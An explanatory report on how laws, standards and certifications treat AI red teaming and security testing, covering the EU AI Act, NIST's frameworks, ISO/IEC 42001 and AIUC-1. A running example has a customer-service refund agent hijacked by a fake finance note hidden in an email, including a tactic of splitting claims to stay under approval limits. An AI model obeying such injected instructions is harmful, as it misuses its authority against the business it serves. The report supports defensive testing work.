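# Is AI Security Testing Required? Red Teaming in Current Laws, Standards and Frameworks

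## What AI security testing is and how a rule can demand it

AI security testing is any deliberate attempt to find out whether an adversary can attack an AI system, misuse it or make it fail. Its best-known form is red teaming, in which people or automated tools play the attacker and look for failures without a fixed script. The name goes back to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there through American Cold War simulations to the US National Security Agency, whose red teams began probing classified computer systems in the 1980s. Few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Governments and standards bodies have since written it into laws, standards and guidance.

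A compliance officer needs to know whether red teaming a system is required or optional. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing only from providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. Adversarial testing is the Act's term for testing a model with inputs or attacks meant to make it fail, and it includes red teaming. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 was revoked in January 2025, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). *AVISE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI security, cites the Act and the order as declaring red teaming a necessity for AI systems, but neither supports so broad a claim today.

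### Five ways to check one agent

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent, a language model that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds by itself. The retailer could check it in at least five ways, and each would reveal something quite different.

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, within an agreed scope, to find exploitable weaknesses. The testers would look for a leaked password to the payment service, an administrator's page open to the internet, or an account with more power to pay out money than the agent needs. They would then exploit what they found rather than only list suspected flaws. They could easily miss an attack made through an email. If a customer's message includes a fake note from the finance department approving a full refund, and the agent obeys it, the attack succeeds without anyone stealing a password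 or breaking into a server. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an attack on an AI assistant that sorts security alerts. The attacker plants instructions in text that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident while the infrastructure remains intact. The paper proposes counting this as penetration if testers state a threat model and show a feasible attack path, the resulting behaviour and an operational objective that the behaviour violates. Usage of the term is not settled, so a company may still be able to satisfy a rule that calls for "a penetration test" without testing how its AI agent responds to malicious instructions.

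Automated scanning is cheaper and shallower. A scanner works through a stored list of known weaknesses, such as outdated software components or, in tools made for language models, phrases that have fooled other models. It would catch the refund agent falling for a familiar trick but would probably not come up with the note from finance. Many tools also give too much weight to a single try. *AVISE* cites an earlier study's conclusion that most security-testing frameworks for language models treat each run as an isolated event, although the same model can respond differently to the same input. A fraudster can also keep trying at no cost by sending the retailer more emails. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing centre, measured the effect of repeated attempts. In the experiments behind its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, five attacks on an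 agent succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each, and 80% with 25 attempts.

A benchmark evaluation gives a model a fixed set of tasks and produces a score. It is one kind of model evaluation, which is any structured measurement of what a model can do or tends to do, whether or not the test is adversarial. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes the purpose of AI evaluations as assessing and comparing how models perform on different tasks. AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich, tests for hijacking, the kind of attack in the refund example. It gives an agent a legitimate task in a simulated office, travel, Slack or banking environment and places an instruction to do something else in the material the agent has to read. Scores like these could help the retailer choose a model to build on, but they would not cover the retailer's own refund tool or approval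 rules.

Stock attacks also become outdated. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best performers on the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest of the benchmark's stock attacks worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The testers developed the new attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the increase did not come from tuning the attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in the three environments for which nobody had designed them.

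That 81% came from red teaming. Red teamers working on the refund agent would write the note from finance, reword it when it failed, attach a doctored receipt, then split one large claim into small ones that each stay below the limit for human approval. Newer models are vulnerable to red teaming too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every one. The models differed sharply in how often the attacks succeeded, so the results still help a buyer choose between them.

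A system may still have flaws after a red team finds none, because other testers, or the same testers with more time, might find them. The results also depend on what the team attacks. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red teaming probes the model alone and neglects the system around it. Testers who chat with the retailer's model without its refund tool attached, for example, will never see an attack move money out of the account. Majumdar and colleagues would have the red team start at the planning stage, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. They also report that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming, which is a problem for any rule that uses the term without defining it.

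An audit compares an organisation's practice and records with a set of criteria. The retailer's auditor might find that nobody approved the agent's refund limit, or that last year's red-team findings are still open. But the auditor would not find the email that gets the agent to pay out money unless the criteria call for a test and somebody runs it.

### Security and safety

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish the two by intent. AI security is resilience against deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, while AI safety is the avoidance of unintended harm. They explain the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver detect accidental corruption, but an adversary can alter the message and recompute the checksum to match. Detecting this kind of tampering requires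 a code that depends on a secret key.

It is a safety failure if the refund agent invents a returns policy and turns away a customer with a valid claim, and a security failure if a stranger talks it into paying out. An incident can be both, for instance when an attacker manipulates the agent into giving other customers false information.

Many rules, and much of the writing about them, blur the distinction between safety and security. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the red teaming of generative AI as testing a model's tendency to produce harmful, illegal or otherwise inappropriate content, including copyright infringement and discrimination. The retailer could test its agent this way with thousands of offensive prompts and never learn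 whether a stranger can get a refund. Article 55 is similarly broad, since its adversarial testing is aimed at "systemic risks", which include risks to public health and fundamental rights as well as public security. Anyone reading a rule that calls for red teaming therefore has to check which failures the testers are supposed to look for.

### Four kinds of rule

Rules on testing come in four kinds. The first specimen below condenses Article 55; the other three are invented for illustration.

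| Kind of rule | What it requires | Specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Named-test rule | A particular kind of test, sometimes with a method and a pass mark | "Providers shall conduct and document adversarial testing of the model." |
| Process rule | An assessment and treatment of risks, with the choice of test left to the organisation | "The organisation shall assess the security risks of its AI systems and treat them." |
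| Outcome rule | A result, with no prescribed way to reach or prove it | "The system shall resist attempts by third parties to alter its behaviour." |
| Disclosure rule | Publication or reporting of tests and findings | "The developer shall publish a summary of its security tests and their results." |

Under the process rule, the retailer might red team its agent. It might instead decide that a low refund limit and a human check on every payment deal with the risk well enough, and write down why. Few developers would want to disclose that they had run no tests, but doing so would satisfy the disclosure rule as worded here.

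Rules in other fields also have to prescribe either a means or a result. ISO/IEC (2021), the drafting rules shared by the two main international standards bodies, uses a table as an example. A design requirement is that the table have four wooden legs, and a performance requirement is that it pass tests of stability and strength. The drafting rules favour performance requirements wherever possible because they leave the most room for technical development, but warn that they can lead to long and costly testing. They also ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong", because a requirement has to be objectively verifiable. This is difficult for an outcome rule for AI. A table can be loaded with a known weight, but the test results for an email-reading agent were 11% or 81% depending on who attacked it.

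A process rule can also push an organisation towards a test that the rule doesn't mention. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argues that without repeatable adversarial testing, a company will struggle to produce the evidence expected under the EU AI Act. This may well be sound advice, but it is a prediction about what will persuade an auditor rather than a duty in the Act's text. The evidence on which kind of rule works best is thin.

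### "Shall", "should" and "may"

In an international standard, "shall", "should", "may" and "must" have fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation has to meet to claim conformity with the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course that the drafters think particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" marks a permission. ISO and IEC reserve "must" for constraints from outside the standard, such as a law of nature or conditions in a particular country. So if a standard states that "the organisation should red team its AI systems", an organisation can skip the exercise and still claim conformity, but it could not do so if the wording were "shall".

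Even a "shall" in a standard is not binding by itself, so a retailer that never claims conformity can ignore it. In a law, "shall" binds everyone within the law's scope, whether or not they agreed to it. A law or contract can also make a voluntary standard binding. If a bank's contract with the retailer requires the agent to conform to a standard, the "shall" clauses become contractual duties, while the "should" clauses remain advice unless the contract makes them mandatory too.

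Even the non-binding content of a standard can matter in a dispute. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in the newsletter of KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standardisation, warn that judges and contractual partners may take the view that a company knew of this content and should have followed it. A retailer that does not follow a "should" would do well to record its reasons.

### Five questions and a scale

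The same five questions will sort out any of these rules.

1. Who is bound? Article 55 binds the provider of a very capable general model. The retailer that rents such a model to answer emails is normally outside it, and the provider's tests will not have covered the retailer's refund tool.
2. What is the operative verb? This means the verb attached to the test itself. A document can be full of "shall" and still put red teaming under "should".
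3. Which test is named, if any? "Testing", "evaluation" and "adversarial testing" are not interchangeable, and the first two leave room for a benchmark score.
4. Who judges whether the test was enough? The person who runs the test need not be the person who judges it. The EU AI Act's *Recital 114* allows for internal testing or independent external testing, which settles who may carry out the work and leaves open who decides that it was adequate.
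5. What follows if nobody does the test? A statute need not carry a fine. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, as Prabhakar and colleagues describe it, the government can request information, issue guidance and disclose non-compliance, but the Act sets no fines or criminal penalties for private companies.

Prabhakar and colleagues also offer a way to grade how much detail a country's rules contain. Their framework for comparing national AI regulation includes a five-point scale for red-teaming requirements:

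1. The policy makes no mention of red teaming.
2. It encourages red teaming but does not define it.
3. It mentions red teaming and gives some guidelines.
4. It clearly defines the requirements.
5. It sets comprehensive requirements, including specific methods and scenarios.

The points on the red-teaming scale are in order, but the distance between them has no meaning, so a 4 is not twice a 2. A high score also does not mean that red teaming is mandatory. The framework grades legal force on a separate scale, from purely informational documents to statutes with strong enforcement powers, so a detailed voluntary guide can score 5 for red teaming and 2 for force. This separation is sensible, but the red-teaming scale does not fully maintain it. Its second point combines weak force ("encouraged") with missing detail ("not defined"), so a law that ordered developers to red team their models without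 further explanation would have no obvious place on the scale.

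## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: red teaming as a recommendation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, publishes both voluntary guidance for industry and security controls that federal agencies must apply. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any sector. Companies can adopt as much of it as they like, and NIST does not penalize those that ignore it.

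The core of the framework is a list of 72 outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories, grouped under four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture. Map covers establishing what a system is for and what could go wrong with it, Measure covers assessing those risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. NIST warns that the list is not a checklist, and none of the subcategories mentions red teaming.

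### Prompt injection in the four functions

Prompt injection means changing the input to a language model so that the system behaves in a way its owner did not intend. An attacker can type an instruction into the system, which is the direct form, or plant it in material the system will probably retrieve, which is the indirect form. The fake note from the finance department, hidden in a customer's email to the refund agent, is closer to the indirect form because the fraudster never opens a session with the agent.

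Under Govern, the retailer names the people accountable for the agent and decides how much scrutiny a system needs at each level of risk. It also needs a policy on third-party components, because it rents the model. Subcategory Govern 4.3 calls for practices that make AI testing possible, which might mean providing a budget and a test account. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so the retailer decides how much refund fraud it can tolerate.

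Under Map, staff write down what the agent does, who can reach it, which parts come from other companies, and how likely and how severe each kind of harm is. They must include prompt injection, and that entry might note that any customer's email can contain instructions and that the agent can pay out $200 without a person's approval.

The outcome in Measure 2.7, the subcategory on security, is that the system's security and resilience against the risks identified under Map "are evaluated and documented". The wording includes neither "shall", which would mark a requirement, nor "should", which would mark a recommendation. It does not specify the method, the depth, who does the testing or what counts as a pass. A red team exercise would satisfy it, and a benchmark score or a review of the agent's design on paper probably would too.

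Because it refers to Map, Measure 2.7 also covers only the security risks identified during mapping. If the retailer did not identify prompt injection then, Measure 2.7 does not call for evaluating it. Even if it did, Measure 1.1 allows the retailer to leave the risk unmeasured, provided that it starts with its most significant risks and documents those it will not or cannot measure.

Measure 2.6, the equivalent subcategory on safety, is stricter. It calls for an organisation to demonstrate that its system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. Measure 2.7 has no such threshold, so the retailer could find that its agent obeys the note from finance every time, document that result, and have done everything Measure 2.7 describes. The introduction to the Measure function recommends that AI systems "should be tested before their deployment and regularly while in operation",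 without specifying a method.

Under Manage, the retailer responds to what it found. The framework lists four options. The retailer could mitigate the risk by lowering the refund limit, transfer it by buying insurance against fraud, avoid it by taking the refund tool away from the agent, or accept it and absorb the losses. Whichever it chooses, Manage calls for a record of the remaining risk, a way to switch the agent off and a plan for monitoring the agent in use.

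### What the Generative AI Profile suggests

NIST's companion document for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is better known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. NIST wrote it under Executive Order 14110 and still listed it in 2026, after the order was revoked. It is more specific than the main framework and attaches about 200 "suggested actions" to the subcategories. Eleven of these actions mention red teaming. The letters in each action's label stand for Govern (GV), Map (MP), Measure (MS) and Manage (MG).

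| Action | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| GV-3.2-002 | Consider adjusting roles for large or complex systems, including roles in red teaming |
| GV-4.1-002 | Set policies for measuring risk in context, with exercises such as red teaming or independent evaluation |
| MP-5.1-005 | Use adversarial role-play, red teaming or chaos testing to find unforeseen failures |
| MS-1.1-006 | Seek feedback from affected communities, through feedback mechanisms or red teaming |
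| MS-1.1-008 | Work out where exercises such as red teaming would be most useful |
| MS-1.3-002 | Carry out evaluations, red teaming, impact assessments or similar exercises with people who know the context of use |
| MS-2.7-007 | Red team for resilience against attacks such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction, and against misuse of the system to attack others |
| MS-2.8-002 | Document the instructions given to red teamers |
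| MS-2.10-001 | Red team for leaks of training data and of personal or confidential information |
| MS-2.11-002 | Include red teaming among the ways of measuring bias |
| MG-1.3-002 | Monitor whether risk controls work, for example through red teaming |

Only MS-2.7-007 and MS-2.10-001 suggest red teaming outright. The others list it as one method among several or cover how to organise it. MS-2.7-007 is the one that matters for the refund agent, because it specifies a method where Measure 2.7 does not and explicitly mentions prompt injection. Two further actions, MP-2.3-005 and MS-4.2-001, suggest regular adversarial testing.

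The actions are suggestions, although their imperative wording ("Perform AI red-teaming") can make them look like orders when read out of context. NIST adds that not every action is relevant to every organisation. For example, an action meant for a model's developer may not apply to a retailer that rents the model.

The profile describes four kinds of red team:

- **General public.** Ordinary users try the system and bring their own experience to it. This works better with large groups.
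- **Expert.** Specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity do the probing.
- **Combination.** Experts refine or check the prompts that members of the public write, which helps when specialists are hard to find.
- **Human and AI.** A generative model works alongside people, which can cost less than a team of people alone.

NIST ties the quality of red teaming results to the background and expertise of the team. For the refund agent, a hundred shoppers might come up with more excuses for a refund than two security engineers would, but they would be less likely to hide an instruction in the formatting of a receipt. NIST also suggests that the people running the exercise should not be directly involved in developing the model they test, and that organisations should analyse the results further before basing decisions on them.

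An appendix to the profile warns that current methods of testing before release may be inadequate, unsystematic or badly matched to the setting in which people will use the system. Passing a professional licensing exam does not show that a model can do the job, and attempts to jailbreak a model (to talk it past its restrictions) may not systematically assess its reliability. Laboratory results may also carry over poorly to real use, in part because small changes in a prompt can change the output. The outdated stock attacks that CAISI, NIST's testing centre, improved on show how misleading a laboratory test can be.

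These warnings support testing again after release. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026). A retailer that red teams its agent only once, before launch, has followed MS-2.7-007 but not the suggestions to repeat adversarial testing.

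### Where NIST's AI documents stand in late 2026

NIST has several AI security documents in progress, and none yet makes testing a baseline requirement. Some have unfamiliar names because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents issued before the order keep their titles.

NIST is revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In version 1.0, NIST promised a formal review by 2028 at the latest. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the concept for a dedicated profile for operators of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. NIST intends the profile to point operators towards practices "to consider", which does not suggest a future mandate.

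The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Its preliminary draft, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and attacks that use AI. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held working sessions in April and May. NIST lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" on its *Cyber SI Profile* page. The profile is voluntary, though the consultancy KPMG (2026) thinks regulators may come to use it as a benchmark of diligence.

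NIST's control overlays have the best chance of making AI testing a baseline requirement. An overlay adapts the general catalogue of federal security controls to one type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* lists five planned cases: language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026, but the overlays are still in development. A finished overlay could add a penetration test or red-team exercise for every AI agent that a federal agency runs, and federal security staff would already know how to apply the overlay.

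On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, open for comment until 18 December. It should give testers a shared vocabulary for describing the attacks they tried, but it does not require anyone to test.

### How NIST's text binds federal agencies

NIST's security controls, unlike its AI framework, are backed by law. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to protect their information systems, including those that contractors run for them. FIPS 200, a mandatory NIST standard, requires agencies to choose controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Separate rules apply to national security systems. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, bases its guidance for securing AI-enabled systems on the same catalogue.

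Control CA-8 in that catalogue specifically calls for penetration testing, but the organisation decides how often to test and which systems or components to cover.

Whether an agency has to apply CA-8 depends on whether it rates the system low, moderate or high, according to the harm that a security failure could cause. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, lists a baseline, or starting set of controls, for each rating. CA-8 is only in the baseline for high-impact systems, where a failure could have severe or catastrophic effects. That baseline also calls for an independent tester. An extension, CA-8(2), covers red-team exercises that simulate an adversary's attempt to compromise the organisation. None of the three baselines includes it, so an agency runs these exercises only if it chooses to or another rule requires them.

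A federal benefits office might use an agent, much like the retailer's, to read claimants' emails and release payments. SP 800-53 doesn't exempt AI, so the agent falls under the baseline of the system it is part of. If the office rates that system high, it must either get an independent penetration test or justify leaving the control out. If it rates the system moderate, the baseline requires scans for known vulnerabilities and an assessment of the controls, but no penetration test.

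Even the high rating does not guarantee a test of prompt injection. The office could name only its servers and user accounts as the components to attack, and the testers might never send the agent a malicious email. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would count an attack through such an email as penetration, but CA-8 does not specify whether it qualifies. An office that wants the agent tested has to include it in the scope of the test.

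A senior agency official authorises the system to operate if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. If the agency skips a required control, the official can refuse authorisation and the annual independent evaluation required by the 2014 act can expose the gap, but the agency does not face a fine.

### Claiming alignment without testing

A company can call itself "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" without ever having red teamed its own system. The framework is voluntary, and NIST allows organisations to select among the subcategories, set their own risk tolerance and document the risks they choose not to measure. NIST also does not certify anyone against the framework, whereas a company that claims to follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, can have an outside auditor check the claim. A customer therefore can't tell from the word "aligned" how much red teaming a company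 has done, if any.

The argument for leaving the method open is that the right test depends on the system. If the retailer's agent only drafted replies for an employee to approve, a successful injection would produce an odd draft, and a few hours of testing might be enough. An agent that sends money without approval needs much more testing. A single compulsory test would be excessive for the first agent and could be too weak for the second. Organisations might also focus on passing the test instead of securing their systems. NIST cautions that they can oversimplify or game their measurements. Few people would want NIST to have fixed a list of attacks in January 2023, before most companies had deployed any agents.

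This is a good argument against prescribing one method for everybody, but a much weaker one for letting a company claim alignment without disclosing whether it tested at all. A rule could leave the choice of test open and still require a company to state which test it ran, on which version of the system, and why it thought that was enough. The framework already has places for most of this information, in the record under Measure 2.7 and the list of unmeasured risks under Measure 1.1, but it doesn't require a company to show either to anybody. A bank considering buying the retailer's agent should ask for both. If prompt injection is on the list of unmeasured risks, or in neither document, the bank will have to arrange the test itself.

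## ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1: two certificates that treat testing differently

Nobody certifies companies against NIST's framework, but a company that wants outside confirmation of how it handles AI can get a certificate under voluntary standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1, a private standard from an American start-up, covers a particular AI agent, and the start-up tests the agent by attacking it before issuing the certificate.

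### What a management-system certificate covers

A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. A certificate against a management-system standard confirms that the organisation runs those routines as the standard requires, not that any product is secure. The retailer could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its refund agent still obeys some fake notes from finance, provided the retailer had assessed and treated the risk and a manager had accepted what remained.

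Certification bodies separate from ISO and IEC issue the certificates. Their auditors read records, interview staff and compare what they find with the standard's "shall" clauses. The organisation seeking certification decides which of its activities the management system covers, so a buyer should check that the certificate's scope includes the refund agent.

### From risk assessment to the Statement of Applicability

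The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as an Indian standard. Its central procedure would apply to the refund agent as follows.

1. **Risk assessment.** The retailer sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then identifies the risks, judges their consequences and likelihood, and compares the results with its criteria.
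2. **Risk treatment.** It chooses how to treat each risk and determines the controls it needs. A control is any measure that keeps a risk in check or changes it, such as a lower refund limit or a human approval step.
3. **Comparison with Annex A.** It checks its controls against a list of 38 reference controls, to make sure that it has not overlooked one it needs.
4. **Statement of Applicability.** It writes down the necessary controls and gives its reasons for including or excluding each one.
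5. **Approval and operation.** A designated manager approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk. The retailer then has to carry out the plan, verify that it works, and repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when something significant changes.

A separate impact assessment must cover each system's "foreseeable misuse", and the retailer has to consider the results in step 1. Prompt injection is therefore harder to leave off the list than under NIST's framework, because an agent that pays out money based on emails will foreseeably attract fraudulent ones.

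Step 3 is easy to misread because every control in Annex A contains the word "shall", even though the annex opens by stating that organisations do not have to use all of them. A control becomes mandatory only once the organisation has decided that it is necessary. The organisation can also exclude a control for one AI system and keep it for another, or write its own controls.

The Statement of Applicability is therefore the document to ask for, because it shows what the company chose. The certificate shows only that the company made these choices in an orderly way. Some companies publish their statements. The German software company SAP has one on its website that compares its controls with Annex A.

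### What an auditor can fault

The control closest to security testing is A.6.2.4, on verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it is fit for its intended use. The control requires an organisation to "define and document verification and validation measures for the AI system" and to specify criteria for using them.

Neither the main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 nor its 38 controls mention red teaming, penetration testing or adversarial testing. The implementation guidance in Annex B suggests measures such as testing methods, test data and release criteria, and it recommends evaluating the system against the documented criteria. This guidance is optional, and an organisation does not have to explain which parts it ignored. Annex B also lists examples of AI-specific security threats, namely data poisoning (corrupting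 the training data), model stealing and model inversion (recovering training data from a model's outputs). The list is open-ended but does not include prompt injection.

Suppose the retailer runs a benchmark of stored attacks against its agent and never uses a red team. An auditor can't fault it for that choice alone, because the standard leaves the method to the organisation. But the auditor could still raise a nonconformity, the formal term for an unmet requirement, in any of these situations:

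- The retailer included A.6.2.4 but never wrote down its tests or the criteria for using them.
- It excluded A.6.2.4 without a good reason. SureCloud, which sells compliance software, warns that an exclusion with no credible rationale becomes an audit finding.
- It promised in its own plan to red team every release, then skipped one.
- It rated prompt injection as unacceptable, installed a filter on incoming email, and has no evidence that the filter works.

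The last of these leads most directly to an adversarial test. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to verify that its risk treatment is effective, and it is hard to verify a filter for malicious emails without sending it any. Even so, the auditor might accept an afternoon of testing with a prepared list of attacks.

A company with a nonconformity has to correct it and address the cause. If it leaves a serious one open, the certification body can withhold or withdraw the certificate. The company may then lose customers who insist on the certificate, but it does not face a fine. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition, shows that ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, but that status alone does not make it a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act.

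### Two entries in one statement

The retailer also has a tool that summarises internal policy documents for its staff. The retailer decides to red team the refund agent but not the summarising tool. Since Annex A has no control for red teaming, the retailer writes its own, RT-1: "Red team the system before release and after any significant change." The entries below are invented, and their layout loosely follows Aona AI's *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability Template*.

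| RT-1 | Summarising tool | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable? | No | Yes |
| Justification | The tool reads only documents that our own staff wrote. It cannot send messages, make payments or change records. We rate the risk from a manipulated summary as low, because readers can open the original. No law or contract requires a red team. | The agent reads email from anyone and can pay out $200 without approval. We rate the risk from prompt injection as high. |
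| Testing | Under A.6.2.4, staff compare 50 summaries with the originals before each release. | An outside team attacks the complete agent, with its refund tool connected to a dummy account. We do not release it if any attack produces an unauthorised payment. |
| Status | Reassess if the tool gains access to outside text or new permissions. | In progress. First exercise complete, two findings open. |
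| Evidence | Risk assessment R-14, summary checks | Risk assessment R-09, red-team report, list of fixes |
| Owner | Head of internal IT | Head of payments |

The exclusion is defensible because it rests on facts that an auditor can check. Arguing that the supplier has already tested the model would be much weaker, since the supplier never tested the retailer's configuration. Once staff start pasting customers' emails into the summarising tool, strangers can give it instructions through those emails, and the retailer has to assess the risk again.

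For the refund agent, an auditor would look for the red-team report and check that somebody is fixing the two open findings, but would not normally repeat the attacks. According to Aona AI, auditors do not treat a status of "In progress" as a failure and prefer a credible plan to a claim that everything is finished. This encourages honest records, but it also means a customer could see "Applicable: yes" beside a red-team exercise that has not happened yet.

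### ISO/IEC 42119: standards on how to test

ISO and IEC are writing a separate series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, which could give companies and auditors more specific guidance for A.6.2.4. The published Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI systems. Part 3 was still a draft in 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as guidance on verification and validation through formal methods (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), simulation and evaluation.

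Part 7 is the planned part on red teaming. The project began in April 2025, and *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, lists it as an approved work item. This is an early stage, so there is no finished text for companies to follow yet. The scope in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is "guidance for conducting red teaming assessments on AI systems". It covers terminology, the choice of objectives and ways of attacking, and methods for planning and carrying out the work. It also mentions "applicability", so the finished document may help a company judge whether red teaming suits a particular system. Nothing in the scope would require a company to red team.

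Part 8 covers generative systems that take text and return text, which includes most chatbots. Singapore proposed it, with a focus on benchmarking and red teaming, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. It is also an approved work item, though ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* notes that a working group has prepared a draft. The planned standard includes requirements as well as guidance, so a company that claims conformity with it may have to test in a certain way.

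The series should still be useful. Currently, two companies can both report that they "red teamed" an agent when one spent an hour on it and the other a month. A shared method would at least let a customer specify in a contract the testing it expects.

### Which tests AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC's *Response to Consultation* sets out the requirements in the July 2026 release. The company submitted the response to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. Seven of the requirements deal directly with testing the agent's behaviour.

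| Requirement | What the test covers | Who tests | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| B001 | Resistance to adversarial inputs and prompt injection | A third party, according to the title | At least quarterly, according to the controls |
| C002 | The agent's risk categories, before deployment | The company itself | At system changes that need formal review or approval |
| C010 | Harmful outputs, such as offensive content or deception | Outside experts | At least every 3 months |
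| C011 | Outputs outside the agent's intended scope | Outside experts | At least every 3 months |
| C012 | Other high-risk outputs that the company has identified | Outside experts | At least every 3 months |
| D002 | Hallucinations, meaning made-up information | Outside experts | At least every 3 months |
| D004 | Unauthorised actions and access through the agent's tools | Outside experts | At least every 3 months |

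B001 and D004 matter most for the refund agent, and AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as an example. As AIUC describes the process, the company would show that the agent can call only approved tools, has transaction limits and keeps a record of every call. An outside assessor would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions beyond its scope. The report would record the findings, the fixes and the retest, and the company using the agent would decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

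This is much more specific than ISO/IEC 42001, but the wording has some gaps. AIUC-1 writes each requirement as an instruction, with controls under it worded as "shoulds" and "mays". The instructions in C010 to C012, D002 and D004 call for testing by outside experts every three months. B001, the main security requirement, calls only for an "adversarial testing program". Its quarterly schedule is one of the "shoulds", which lists red teaming as an example alongside prompt injection assessments, jailbreaking attempts and simulated malicious tool calls. A company could therefore argue that another kind of adversarial test is enough.

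In practice a company has less discretion than this suggests, because AIUC runs the recurring technical tests itself. AIUC also keeps a public registry that lists which items are mandatory and which requirements apply to each kind of agent. In its submission, AIUC labels several requirements optional, including those on human review of risky outputs and on quality management, but none of the seven in the table.

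None of the seven sets a pass mark, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. Two certified agents could therefore differ considerably in how well they resist attack, and a buyer needs the test report to compare them.

### Who stands behind AIUC-1

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents and issues the certificates. Outside audit firms accredited by AIUC check the applicant's controls. Schellman, one of these firms, describes its role as collecting audit evidence, reporting and giving guidance on certification. BSI, the British standards and certification company, audits governance, policies and operational controls. The "third party" in the technical tests is therefore independent of the applicant but not of AIUC, which sells the certificate.

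AIUC is also in the insurance business. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that it has raised $40 million for a standard backed by insurance underwriting. In October 2026 it partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations launched an assurance certification, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

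A company that sells certificates has a reason to pass its customers, but if it also pays when an agent causes a loss, it has a reason to fail the weak ones. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, emphasises the second reason. Its summary argues that insurance through the insurance market Lloyd's of London gives the tester "skin in the game". The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss falls on AIUC rather than on the insurers at Lloyd's. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in third-party assurance, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create false confidence across many institutions at once.

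### Whether certification rewards paperwork

Critics often say that certification rewards companies for producing documents rather than for securing their systems. The text of ISO/IEC 42001 supports this criticism. Of the 38 controls in Annex A, 25 call for the organisation to document something, and none contains the word "test". A company could get much of the way to certification without anyone testing its AI by attacking it.

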